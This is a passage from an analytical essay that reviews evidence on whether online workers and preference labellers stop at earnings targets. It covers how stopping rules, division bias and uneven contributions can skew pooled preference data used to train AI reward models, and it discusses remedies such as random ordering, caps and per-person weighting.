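The spikes at 20 and 25 cents come after 16 and 26 blocks, so they can't be explained by workers stopping at a round number of blocks. Those workers would have stopped at 20, 30 or 40 blocks, with 22, 26 or 28 cents. They might account for part of the preference for whole cents, since the total first passes 26 and 28 cents at blocks 30 and 40. But the same preference appeared at seven other totals where the first block isn't a round number. The best evidence for earnings targets is therefore the spikes at 20 and 25 cents, which presumably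 account for only some of the 11 extra people.

Horton and Chilton see another sign of income targets in the workers who kept going for 50 blocks or more, when pay had fallen below 40 cents an hour. They suggest that these people wanted the full 30 cents and quit when they realised they could never get it. Another explanation they mention is that some workers thought the amounts were in dollars. One worker emailed to insist on this, and the researchers replied with screenshots. To anyone who made this mistake, the block after the fiftieth would have seemed to pay about $38 an hour, so continuing would have been sensible.

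Others may have liked the task. In a later Prolific experiment, reported in Adamo and Cantarella's *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), one participant spent about 7 hours and 40 minutes finding emojis in grids and never pressed the button to quit. When asked why, the participant replied, "I completed all 3 sections because I enjoyed it."

### How far the clicking task resembles labelling

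Workers in the 2010 experiments tried to click on a bar and either hit or missed it, so they did not have to judge or compare anything. Horton and Chilton found that misses were associated with faster cursor movements, but they do not report whether workers missed more in the last block before a round earnings total. That result would have been the study's closest evidence on careless labeling. Horton and Chilton timed individual clicks, so the data might still show whether workers hurried in that block.

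The sums were also tiny. A worker with 24.7 cents who did one more block to pass 25 earned about a third of a cent for six seconds' work, so even a slight preference for round totals could be enough to keep someone going. A labeller with $9.50 who wants $10 may have to read two long answers to get there. The experiment can't show whether workers would still aim for round totals if it took that much more effort. It also can't show whether workers who stopped at 25 cents left Mechanical Turk for the day or went straight on to another job.

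Adamo and Cantarella give a reason to doubt that short experiments predict workers' longer-term behaviour. They recruited 1,632 Prolific workers in Great Britain and compared their behaviour in the emoji task with a week of their ordinary work on the platform. Each grid in the task was larger than the last but paid the same, so workers earned less for their time as they went on, much as they did in the clicking job. When pay differed from what workers expected by 1%, their working time changed by about 1.15% in the experiment but only 0.3% to 0.4% in their ordinary work.

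The difference came mainly from workers who could not accurately recall that week's earnings. Those who remembered their earnings well responded about as much in ordinary work as they did in the experiment. Both the emoji task and the clicking job showed workers their total on screen. A labeller who has to open another page to see their total, or who moves between several platforms in an evening, would find it harder to stop at exactly $10.

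## Later evidence on whether online workers stop at earnings targets

Horton and Chilton inferred earnings targets from where people stopped clicking. Since then, researchers have asked online workers about their goals, assigned goals to them, and changed their pay partway through a job. The results are evidence about the first two premises, that labellers hold earnings targets and that these targets determine when they stop. Many online workers seem to have an earnings target, but far fewer seem to stop when they reach it.

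### Having a target and stopping at it

Abbas and Gadiraju (2022), in *Goal-Setting Behavior of Workers on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, asked 105 workers on Mechanical Turk and 100 on Prolific what goals they wanted to set for their crowd work. They mentioned money most often. One Mechanical Turk worker tried to make at least $20 a day and wrote, "The hours I work are tied to my earnings goal". This person's hours varied with how much each job paid, as income targeting predicts. A Prolific worker hoped to earn £100 a month, but a monthly goal is little evidence of when a worker ends any one session.

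Some workers had goals that would lead them to stop for reasons unrelated to money. One wanted to complete five tasks a day, and another wanted to work at least three hours. Others wanted to avoid mistakes, and one signed up for studies only when able to give them enough time and attention. The worker who hoped for £100 a month also thought it important to give researchers good information, so a person can have an earnings target and still care about accuracy.

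The survey can't show how common earnings targets are. Abbas and Gadiraju invited people to name goals, and the Mechanical Turk workers were unusually committed, with at least 10,000 approved tasks each. The researchers don't report how many workers named a sum or how many would stop working once they reached it.

Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, asked offline workers about stopping. They surveyed 63 people who sell a magazine on commission on the streets of Stockholm. Of the 62 who answered, 32 had an earnings target. Seven of those 32 (22%) said they would stop if they reached it early, and the other 25 said they would keep selling. The seven make up 11% of everyone who answered, but even this figure may be too high, because six of the 30 sellers without a target (20%) also chose "stop working", although the question made no sense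 for them.

Adamo and Cantarella asked their British Prolific workers whether they set weekly targets for earnings, hours or tasks, and measured how many hours each person worked in a week when pay was better or worse than expected. Someone who stops at £30 would work about 9% fewer hours when pay is 10% higher. But workers with earnings targets worked slightly more when pay was better, as other workers did, and any difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

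These estimates don't rule out some targeting. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that at most about one in seven of the people who reported an earnings target could have been cutting their hours in proportion to any rise in pay, assuming the rest behaved like workers who reported no target. Weekly data can also miss targets for a single evening. A worker who always logs off at £5 can still work longer in well-paid weeks by logging on more often.

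One result in the same data does suggest targeting. When workers expected higher hourly pay, those with earnings targets increased their hours less than half as much as those without. But this was the only one of twelve such comparisons to reach statistical significance, and the version based on pay per task showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Workers with earnings targets also worked more hours at the same pay. The target may have kept them working, as it does for the labeller in the $10 example, or people who depend more on the money may be more likely to set one.

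Johnson and Weinhardt (2014), in *The effect of financial goals and incentives on labor*, assigned financial goals to workers in an online market where anyone could quit at any time and start another employer's job almost immediately. Across the whole sample, the goals did not lead workers to stop once they reached them. When the researchers split the sample, western workers produced the most when they had a goal and low pay, while non-western workers did not show this effect. The western result resembles the $10 example, in which a target doubles output at the lowest rate. But a difference between subgroups can easily arise by chance, and a goal assigned by an employer may matter less to workers than one they choose themselves.

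### What workers did when pay changed

If some workers stop at an earnings target, they should do less when pay rises and more when it falls. Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2023), in *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, tested this on 1,158 Mechanical Turk workers, who transcribed short German passages from images. Each worker received 10 cents for taking the job and 15 cents for each of the first six images. Those who finished the six learned that further images would pay a randomly assigned 12, 15 or 18 cents each, and that they could stop.

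Someone who wanted $2 from this job would have needed 15 images at the lower rate, 13 at the unchanged rate and 12 at the higher one. Workers instead did more images when pay was higher, averaging 11.0 after the cut, 13.4 at the unchanged rate and 14.6 after the rise. The estimated elasticity was 0.89 for the cut and 0.44 for the rise, which suggests a stronger response to the cut. This difference was clearest in the share of workers who quit immediately, which was 32% after a cut, 14% when pay stayed the same and 5.5% after a rise. Even there the statistical evidence was modest, and for the average number of images the difference between the two responses could be due to chance. Accuracy was about 97% in all three groups.

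Doerrenberg and colleagues argue that a standard model without earnings targets explains these results best. In that model, people value each extra dollar a little less than the one before, so they respond more to a cut than to an equal rise. The researchers have a weaker case against a rival explanation that also doesn't require earnings targets. Some workers may have had a reservation wage between 12 and 15 cents an image, which would explain why so many quit after the cut. The researchers reply that Mechanical Turk workers accept much less, but they rely partly on Horton and Chilton's figure of $1.38 an hour, which Horton later disowned.

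The payment schedule also allows an unplanned test of whether workers stop at round totals. After six images, a worker had earned exactly $1.00, including the 10 cents for taking the job. In the group whose pay did not change, 14% left at that point, compared with an average of about 9% of the remaining workers after each earlier image. Some of this difference of around five percentage points may be due to the message telling workers that they could stop. So at most a few percent of those who reached $1.00 seem to have stopped because of the sum, though others may have been aiming for $2 or $5.

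The experiment could also have missed a larger target for the whole evening. Someone who wanted $10 could have left when the rate fell to 12 cents and earned the rest from another employer. The experiment therefore tests whether workers had a target for this job, and provides less evidence about when they logged off for the night.

Adamo and Cantarella's data cover a full week of work as well as a single job. In the emoji task, one of the three sections paid a rate based on what the worker had said they would like to earn in five minutes. Another paid 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent more than that rate, and the third paid less by the same percentage. For the ordinary week, they compared each worker's actual pay with the pay the worker had expected.

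The table gives the percentage change in working time for a 1% change in pay. Where there are two figures, they come from different ways of measuring pay or correcting for errors in it.

| Change in pay | Emoji task | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay that the worker expected | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Any difference from expected pay | 1.14 to 1.15 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| Pay below expectation | 1.49 to 1.50 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
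| Pay above expectation | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.94 |

All the figures are positive, so people worked more when pay was higher. If most workers had been stopping at fixed sums, the figures would have been negative. The ordinary-week results are less reliable because nobody randomised pay in that week, and workers may have stayed on longer when good studies were available.

In the emoji task, pay below expectation had about twice the effect of pay above it. Adamo and Cantarella interpret this as loss aversion, which is also the basis of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of targets. But the Prolific workers were comparing one rate of pay with another, and they quit sooner when the rate was lower than they expected. An earnings target has the opposite effect, because a labeller aiming for $10 has a reason to keep going when each label pays less than expected. Loss aversion can therefore make workers quit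 over a disappointing rate even if they have no earnings target.

This asymmetry did not appear in the ordinary week. Adamo and Cantarella found no statistically significant effect of pay below expectation. In one of their hourly estimates, pay above expectation had a significantly larger effect than pay below it.

### Attention to earnings

Adamo and Cantarella compared what workers remembered earning with the platform's records and found that the weak response in the ordinary week came mainly from workers who had lost track of their earnings. When pay differed from what they expected, workers who remembered their earnings exactly had an estimated elasticity of 0.89 to 1.00, compared with about 0.7 for someone who recalled twice the true amount. Remembering the number of tasks correctly made less difference.

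The people who remembered their earnings best did not respond most strongly in the emoji task, which suggests that good memory wasn't simply a sign of caring more about pay. Adamo and Cantarella also used a statistical procedure to search 120 possible interactions between workers' characteristics and their responses. The error in recalled earnings was the only characteristic it identified as affecting how workers responded to unexpected pay in the ordinary week. The evidence is still correlational, and they suggest that a future study should manipulate attention directly.

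A running total makes it easier for labellers to stop at an earnings target, but it doesn't necessarily give them one. In the Prolific study, the workers who kept the closest track of their money worked more when pay was unexpectedly good, which is the opposite of targeting. This suggests that a visible total would most likely help labellers notice a poorly paid batch and leave it sooner. The emoji screen showed the total and the rate together, so the study can't separate their effects. A platform could separate them by showing the rate to all its labellers and the total to a random half.

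Hiding workers' total earnings would make it harder for them to stop at a target, but also harder to notice pay cuts. Adamo and Cantarella point out that platforms gain power over workers by controlling how and when workers see their earnings, because those who don't notice a temporary pay cut will keep working much as before.

### How errors in recorded hours can look like targeting

Part of the dispute over targeting comes from a statistical problem called division bias. Researchers often calculate hourly pay by dividing earnings by hours. If the recorded hours are too high, the calculated hourly pay is too low, so long hours appear to go with low pay even when the worker's behaviour never changes.

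Suppose a labeller earns $10 in exactly one hour every evening, but the time is sometimes recorded wrongly. If one evening is recorded as 50 minutes, the calculated pay is $12 an hour. If another is recorded as 75 minutes, it is $8 an hour. The labeller then seems to work less when hourly pay is higher and to stop at $10 each time, with an elasticity of hours worked to hourly pay of −1.

The size of the bias depends on how large the errors are compared with real changes in pay. If β is the true elasticity, σ_w² is the variance of true hourly pay and σ_e² is the variance of the errors in hours (both in logarithms), a simple comparison of hours with calculated pay will tend towards

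$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma_w^2 - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

as long as the errors are unrelated to pay and earnings are recorded correctly. With a true elasticity of 0.5, errors that vary half as much as pay bring the estimate down to zero, and errors that vary as much as pay bring it to −0.25. If pay hardly changes, the estimate approaches −1, which is also what perfect targeting would produce.

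The Prolific data show how large this problem can be. Before any correction, the elasticities for hourly pay in the ordinary week were −0.71 for expected pay and −0.51 for differences from expected pay. They became positive when Adamo and Cantarella used the time that workers' phones had logged on social media to estimate how many hours each person had free for work. The phone's record doesn't share the errors in a worker's memory, so it helps separate real differences in pay from mistakes about hours.

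Ekman and colleagues found the same problem with street-paper sellers, whose hours they measured as the time between the first and last electronic sale of the day. A seller who sold ten copies in the morning and one in the evening would seem to have worked all day for very low hourly pay. The uncorrected elasticity was about −1. It moved towards zero when the researchers used weather to isolate changes in pay, though weather predicted pay only weakly. Sellers also tended to work more the day after a good day.

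Researchers looking for earnings targets in labelling records would also face division bias. If a worker leaves a comparison open during dinner, the session looks long and badly paid. Randomising the pay per label avoids this problem because the researcher knows the rate without dividing earnings by hours.

### Drivers, market vendors and street-paper sellers

To reduce division bias in their 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, Camerer and colleagues estimated a driver's hourly pay from what other drivers earned that day. But Dupas and colleagues point out that if many drivers stay home for the same reason, the remaining drivers earn more per hour. High pay then coincides with fewer hours of driving overall, even if nobody has an earnings target.

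The evidence from taxi drivers has remained mixed. Farber questioned the original method in 2005, reported some evidence of targets in 2008, and found little sign of them in a much larger sample in 2014. Crawford and Meng came closer to Camerer's view. They used targets for both hours and income, which they estimated from what each driver had usually done on the same day of the week.

The Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers provide the strongest case for daily targets, because Dupas and colleagues asked them each day how much money they needed. On average, a driver had a 9% chance of stopping for the day after each passenger. Earning the amount he needed raised that chance by about three percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for time spent riding and waiting. When they also estimated targets by Crawford and Meng's method, the driver's usual income, usual hours and cash need each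 helped predict when he stopped.

Needing money mostly kept drivers working. They were 15 percentage points more likely to work on days when they had a need, and they tended to earn more when the need was larger. The average need was about 200 shillings, more than a typical day's earnings, and drivers earned enough to meet their need on only 41% of the days they had one. Reaching the needed amount raised the chance of stopping by only three points, and most drivers who reached it took another passenger, so they were not following a rule to stop.

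*Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply* (Andersen, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in an Indian market where vendors chose their own hours. The researchers offered some vendors an extra 10, 30 or 60 rupees for each hour at work over two days. Vendors typically earned about 10 rupees an hour. They didn't change their hours on the first day, but on the second they worked about ten minutes longer for each extra 10 rupees in the hourly bonus. Higher pay had a very weak effect on hours, but it didn't reduce them, as it can when people work towards an income target.

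In the other experiment, a foreigner paid some vendors 500 rupees, about a week's earnings, for a pack of betel nuts worth 17. These vendors went home no earlier than the others and haggled just as hard. A vendor with a daily income target should have stopped by mid-morning. Dupas and colleagues, who found that drivers also kept working after winning a lottery, suggest that vendors may have treated such a payment as luck and not counted it towards their target. Some may also have stayed in case another generous customer appeared.

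Andersen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the vendors received the money in the morning and so had time to get used to it. Thakral and Tô's *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021) had found evidence that the earnings level taxi drivers compare their pay with adjusts during the day. If labellers behave the same way, a surprise bonus at the start of the evening would affect when they stop less than one that arrives just before they log off. The Prolific workers did not adjust like this. They kept comparing each section's pay with the amount they had named before the task, rather than with the previous section's pay, but the whole task lasted only about half an hour.

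The Stockholm street-paper sellers took part in an experiment before they answered the survey. A coin flip gave 56 of the 109 sellers an extra 10 kronor for each copy sold electronically during one issue, on top of the usual 40. The other 53 would get the bonus on the next issue. Sellers with the bonus sold 21% more copies, or about 23 extra each, although they could have kept their income the same by selling about 20% fewer.

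That figure depends heavily on the biggest seller, without whom the increase is about 12 copies and could be due to chance. The sellers who were waiting for their bonus may also have saved some effort for the following month, which would exaggerate the difference. But even without the biggest seller, the margin of error excludes a fall as large as 20%. Sellers who said in the survey that they had an earnings target increased their sales by about 30 copies, compared with 7 for those without one. Each group had only about 30 people, but the result doesn't support the idea that people with targets respond to higher pay by finishing early.

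### How common targeting is likely to be

Any estimate of how many preference labellers stop at an earnings target has to come from studies of other workers. In the 2010 clicking experiment, about 11 more of the 99 people finished at round totals than expected. Among the transcribers, the excess at $1.00 was at most about five percentage points, and 11% of the street-paper sellers said they had a target and would stop at it. Among Prolific workers who reported a weekly earnings target, at most about one in seven could have been cutting their hours in proportion to better pay. These numbers measure different things, and the first two miss anyone whose target isn't a round sum. Still, they suggest that perhaps one labeller in twenty to one in ten stops a typical session because of a target. If most labellers did, these studies should have found workers doing less when pay rose, but they generally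 found the reverse.

The share of workers who stop at an earnings target probably varies with how the work is organised. A labeller can't stop at $10 if the tasks run out at $7. The workers in Adamo and Cantarella's study expected to earn about £30 in a usual week, but Prolific's records show that they averaged £22, so some may never have reached the sum they had in mind. Payment delays matter too. A bicycle-taxi driver can spend a fare the same afternoon, while Outlier pays weekly and Prolific workers have to wait for approval. A labeller who needs $10 for tonight's shopping can't get it by doing a few more comparisons, so the clearest motive in Kenya, needing cash that day, doesn't apply.

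Some labellers will still set an earnings target for the evening to motivate themselves. They are most likely to stop when they reach it if plenty of short tasks are available at a steady rate and the screen shows their total earnings.

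## How stopping decisions change whose preferences are counted

A labeller who logs off after earning $10 leaves the remaining comparisons to other people, who may prefer different answers. That could distort the data even if everyone reads every response carefully. To isolate this effect, we assume for now that every label is a careful, honest judgement, so the only thing an earnings target changes is when people stop working.

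### Stopping at a sum favours neither answer

Suppose a platform draws every pair at random from one large pool and pays 25 cents a label. A labeller with a $10 target stops after 40 labels. The content of the 41st pair did not affect that decision, because the labeller never saw it and would have earned 25 cents whichever response they chose. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random, meaning that the reason a value is missing has nothing to do with what the value would have been. Stopping at the target therefore shrinks the sample of the person's preferences without biasing it. Someone who prefers the more concise answer in 60% of the pool will, on average, prefer it in 60% of the 40 pairs they label.

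Quitting out of boredom after a run of dull pairs doesn't skew the pooled labels, as long as the next pair is random and labellers label every pair they open. A gambler likewise can't change the odds at roulette by choosing when to leave. Labellers can skew the labels if they open a long pair and log off without labelling it, because the pair's content then affects whether it gets a label.

An earnings target does change how many labels each person supplies. If person i supplies N_i labels and prefers the concise answer in a share p_i of them, the share in the pooled data is

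$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i N_i\,p_i}{\sum_i N_i} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N_i,\,p_i)}{\bar N}$$

where p̄ and N̄ are averages over people. The last term is zero when people who supply many labels have the same tastes, on average, as people who supply few. Otherwise the pooled data lean towards the heavier contributors. Statisticians know this problem as informative cluster size, a cluster here being one person's set of labels. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) gives the example of surgeons. Those who treat many patients may get better results than those who treat few, in which case an average over patients looks better than an average over surgeons.

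### How a pay rise can shift the pooled preference

Suppose half the labellers are targeters, and the effort costs and $10 target are the same as in the earlier example. Targeters prefer the concise answer 60% of the time and the others prefer it 40% of the time, so the average across all labellers is 50%.

| Pay per label | Labels per targeter | Labels per other worker | Pooled labels favouring concise answers | Same figure with each person weighted equally |
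|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 40 | 20 | 53.3% | 50% |
| 25 cents | 40 | 25 | 52.3% | 50% |
| 30 cents | 34 | 30 | 50.6% | 50% |
| 40 cents | 40 | 40 | 50.0% | 50% |

Raising the rate from 25 to 30 cents moves the pooled figure from 52.3% to 50.6%, even though no labeller's preferences have changed. A developer comparing the two batches could conclude that labellers had started to like longer answers. Targeters are overrepresented here because in this model a target keeps people working. If targets made people quit early, they would skew the data in the opposite direction.

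These figures probably overstate the effect, because they assume that half of labellers stop a typical session because of a target, while the evidence suggests that at most one in ten does. With one targeter in ten, the average labeller would favour concise answers 42% of the time, and the pooled figure would be 43.0% at 25 cents and 42.2% at 30 cents. The 20-point gap in taste is also invented, and no published study seems to have checked whether people with earnings targets prefer different AI outputs. People who depend on the money may set targets more often and also want different things from a chatbot, but that is a guess.

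### How widely labellers' tastes vary

People's preferences differ enough that counting some people more than others could change the results. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people on Prolific and asked each to hold six conversations with language models and score the replies. They linked every score to the participant's identifier and profile. Their ranking of 21 models depended on whose scores they used. One model fell seven places when they counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven when they counted only participants in Africa. Participants who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, disagreed about the replies.

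Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. When they drew the group only from men or only from white participants, the chosen model tended to suit everyone else less well. No choice could have pleased most people, since even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen.

A larger survey found similar variety within single countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday chatbot requests, each with four possible responses, some reflecting religious or traditional values and others secular ones. In every country the typical person's choices were balanced, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly one way or the other. So even a pool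 of labellers with the right mix of nationalities could produce different overall preferences if some members did much more of the labelling.

### A few people can supply most of the labels

In several well-known datasets, some workers did much more of the work than others. Roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers provided about 80% of the data that Anthropic's researchers collected from the platform for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, five of 56 contractors provided around half of the data. The pattern is common in other crowd work too. In the three datasets examined in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the tasks.

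Earnings targets are not needed to explain why a few people label far more than the rest. OpenAI paid the WebGPT contractors by the hour, and the same pattern appears among volunteers. In *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), 170 volunteers labeled Icelandic blog comments, averaging 114 labels each with a median of only 28. Among paid workers, experience may play a part. *Striving to Earn More* (Kaplan, Saito and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 360 Mechanical Turk workers and found that high earners relied more heavily on working through batches of similar tasks.

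Piece rates may add to the concentration. Anthropic's researchers hired people on both Mechanical Turk and Upwork, a freelance marketplace where they could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. But the two marketplaces differ in other ways, so the form of payment may not be the reason.

When a few people supply most of the labels, their individual tastes don't average out. *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* (2026), which deals with data where each unit contributes several measurements, gives the size of this error. If tastes have variance τ² between people, they contribute

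$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_i N_i^2}{\left(\sum_i N_i\right)^2}$$

to the variance of the pooled average. Suppose the standard deviation of taste is 10 percentage points, 20 people supply 80% of the labels in equal parts, and 95 others supply the rest. The pooled figure will then typically miss the true average by about 1.8 points, as if the developer had surveyed only 31 people. That is more than the one-point error from targeters in the example where they make up a tenth of the workforce, and it occurs even if nobody has a target and heavy contributors are no different from other people in general.

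A developer can avoid most of this error by recruiting widely. Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labellers, whom their supplier paid $28 to $90 an hour. Labellers made a mean of 65 comparisons and a median of 67, so the work was fairly evenly spread. The most active person completed 249 conversations, against a median of 26, but contributed only about 0.3% of the data. With the same spread of tastes, the typical error would be about 0.2 points.

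### Comparisons in a fixed order

Many projects give everyone the same comparisons in the same order, which makes stopping decisions matter more. In the example with equal numbers of targeters and others, at 25 cents a label, everyone would judge pairs 1 to 25, only the targeters would judge pairs 26 to 40, and nobody would reach pair 41. The concise answer would win half the time in the early pairs and 60% of the time in the later ones. If the later pairs were about medicine, a reward model could learn that people want concise medical answers in particular. Weighting each person equally would not help, because only targeters labelled those pairs.

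Something like this happened to Friðriksdóttir and colleagues. Their volunteers saw a list of 25 kinds of labelling, such as spotting sarcasm or contempt, and fewer people took part in those further down. The number of comments labelled for each kind ranged from 342 to 1,099. The researchers warn that labels for the less popular kinds may reflect the biases of the few people who did them, and they recommend randomizing the order for each worker. Recruitment probably played a part too, since the researchers had appealed to people's concern about hate speech, which would have drawn them to related tasks.

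Community Alignment used a different kind of fixed order, in which labellers began with prompts the researchers had chosen and then wrote their own. Those who stopped early had less say in which questions entered the data, as well as in which answers were preferred.

Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts. The researchers discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. A worker who carried on to reach an earnings target might therefore have added unusual questions as well as extra labels. Randomizing the order of prompts can't prevent this, because workers choose what to ask next.

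### Skipped pairs and abandoned tasks

Labellers who can choose their tasks can distort the data regardless of when they stop. Suppose half the pairs are short and half are long, and people prefer the concise answer in 40% of short pairs and 60% of long ones. A labeller takes pairs at random until reaching $9, then picks four short ones to get to $10 quickly. On average, 49% of this person's labels favour concise answers, instead of 50%. Someone who picked only short pairs would average 40%. At a flat rate per label, short pairs pay more per minute throughout the session, so all labellers have a reason to prefer them, and an earnings target adds little.

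If some people labelled long pairs, the developer can correct for this by giving those pairs more weight, since it knows the length of every pair. It can't correct for labellers skipping pairs that are hard to choose between, because it doesn't know how they would have chosen. The remaining data then contain too many clear-cut preferences. Anthropic's researchers made a similar selection on purpose by leaving out comparisons in which workers reported only the weakest preference.

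Research on abandoned tasks shows that workers leave selectively. *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing* (Han, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) studied a project in which people judged whether documents were relevant to a search. In that project, 1,157 workers completed tasks, while 4,104 began but gave up. The study found that abandonment significantly affected the evaluation of search systems based on the judgements.

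Han and colleagues also asked 100 workers on each of two platforms, Mechanical Turk and Figure Eight, why they abandoned tasks. On Mechanical Turk, 62.5% mentioned poor pay and the same share mentioned the time a task took. On Figure Eight, nearly 32% mentioned subjective tasks, because they couldn't tell how the employer would judge their answers, compared with only 1% on Mechanical Turk. Preference labelling is subjective almost by definition, so on some platforms workers who worry about having their answers rejected may abandon it.

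Workers also stop because tasks are too difficult. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers looked for faults in computer code, and 106 of those who quit explained why. Sixty-nine said the task was too difficult and 11 said it was too long.

Most of this leaving happens too early for an earnings target to be the cause. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that of 2,742 people who began a task judging whether statements were true, 75% abandoned it and 11% completed it. Almost everyone who left did so after the first statement. The abandonment rate was 18% higher than for an earlier version with fewer questions. An employer worried about whose judgements are missing should therefore look first at the people who leave within a few minutes, and then at those who log off after earning $10.

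### How payment affects who takes part

Payment can change who takes part before any labelling begins. Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016), in *You Get Who You Pay for*, measured the personal values of Mechanical Turk workers and then invited them to a brainstorming task. In one experiment, 83 people chose between 25 cents and a one-in-100 chance of $25. Those who chose the lottery placed more value on novelty and independence, and offered more ideas (6.5 each, compared with 5.7). This kind of link between people's values and how much data they supply distorts a pooled average.

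In their other experiment, Hsieh and Kocielnik offered each person a single reward or none. Payment to a charity tended to attract people who cared more about the welfare of others. Both experiments compared kinds of reward, but neither compared piece rates with hourly pay. The amount may matter less than the kind of reward. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which the rate of pay had no effect on recruitment or participation. A pay rise could still shift the pooled preference in the $10 example, where it changes how much work each person does but not who signs up.

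### Random order, caps and weights

A developer can deal with most of these problems without changing anyone's pay. Giving each labeller the pairs in a different random order ensures that people who stop early and people who carry on label the same mix of pairs. This works only if labellers can't pick their own tasks. If they must be allowed to skip pairs, the developer can at least record which ones they skip.

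A cap per person can fix unequal numbers of labels, which random order does not. In the $10 example, a cap of 25 labels brings the pooled figure to 50% at both 25 and 30 cents. At 25 cents, however, it discards 15 of every 65 labels, so the developer needs 30% more labellers to collect the same number. The busiest workers also lose income. Kirk and colleagues effectively set a cap by asking everyone for six conversations. Some people miscounted or had technical trouble, so the researchers also released a balanced subset.

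Weighting by person keeps all the labels. Each label from person i gets a weight of 1/N_i, where N_i is the number of labels that person gave, both in averages and when a developer fits a reward model. A labeller with 40 labels then has the same total influence as one with 25. *Adjusting for informative cluster size in pseudo-value based regression approaches* (2022), which uses the same weights for medical data, notes that they change the conclusions only when cluster size is informative.

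Weighting people equally lets those with very few labels add a lot of random variation. *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* expresses this through the harmonic mean of the number of labels per person, which small numbers pull down sharply. If half the people supply 40 labels and half supply 25, the harmonic mean is 30.8, close to the ordinary average of 32.5, so weighting adds almost no noise. If half supply 98 labels and half supply two, the ordinary average is 50 but the harmonic mean is 3.9, so the weighted result is about as noisy as if everyone had supplied four labels. Dropping people with few labels reduces the noise, and Zhang and colleagues offer a subset limited to labellers with at least ten conversations, but this removes the people who stopped early.

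Weighting can also introduce an error when people stop because of the answer they just gave. In an extreme case, every labeller prefers the concise answer half the time and quits immediately after first choosing the longer one. The pooled labels still split evenly, but the average of the labellers' individual percentages for the concise answer is about 31%. An earnings target at a fixed rate per label doesn't cause this problem, because the worker earns the same for either answer.

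Caps and weights both require a record of who made each label, which outsiders often lack. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public dataset came from about 115 people but doesn't record who supplied which label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes a better example, HelpSteer2, whose creators at first released only average scores but later added the individual ones. PRISM and Community Alignment include identifiers, so researchers could already test whether people who supply more labels have different preferences.

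Even perfect weighting gives equal influence only to the people who took part. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) recommends recruiting more diverse people and deciding explicitly how to weight their views, for example on the model of a jury. Recruitment is difficult. Zhang and colleagues needed labellers who knew some English in all five countries. People over 55 often needed help with the software by video call, and many of their labels arrived late or incomplete.

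## Whether labels made close to a target are worse

A labeller who has earned $9.50 and wants $10 may read the last two comparisons less carefully than the first 38. The argument that earnings targets lead to bad data depends mostly on whether this happens. No published study seems to have compared preference labels by how close the worker was to a pay total, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

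### Reasons to hurry, and reasons not to

Workers paid per label can earn more per hour by rushing at any point in a session, so a worker who rushes only near their income target must either grow more impatient as the target gets closer or see the last label as a formality.

In the model where dollars below $10 count double, working faster is worth more on every label up to the target, but so is avoiding rejection, because the lost pay also counts double. If the platform rarely checks the work, the labeller should rush until reaching $10 and then slow down. If it checks strictly, the labeller should take more care before $10 than after.

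A third idea, from psychology, is the goal gradient, the tendency to put in more effort as a reward gets closer. A labeller might then do more comparisons per hour without becoming less careful. It may also be that nothing changes near $10, because labellers have settled habits or expect someone to check each task. Or labellers could become less careful after they meet the target, when the money matters less, though this would affect only those who keep working.

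### Quality over months of work

The largest body of data suggests that workers' accuracy changes little over time. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* covers Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy on descriptions averaged 97.9% when they started the job and 96.6% when they left it. Accuracy on questions and answers fell from 88.4% to 87.5%. Checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, although they had become about 25% faster.

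About 7% of the workers describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, did gradually begin to save effort by using stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. The sentences were true, so the change did not show up in accuracy scores. This kind of shortcut is even harder to detect in preference labels, which usually have no correct answer.

The same researchers tested whether workers do only as much as they must. They asked 1,134 people to judge whether short descriptions matched images, and mixed in gold questions, whose answers the researchers already knew. Some workers faced rejection if they scored below 96% on the gold questions, others only if they scored below 70%. Half could see their score. Workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%. Of the 267 who could see that they needed 96%, 200 quit after dropping below it. People seemed to have a natural level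 of care and to leave when it didn't meet the requirement.

These averages could still hide a rush at the end of each evening. Suppose a checker who is normally right 88% of the time guesses on the last two of every 40 yes-or-no questions. Overall accuracy falls to about 86%, and because this happens every evening, the average looks steady over the months.

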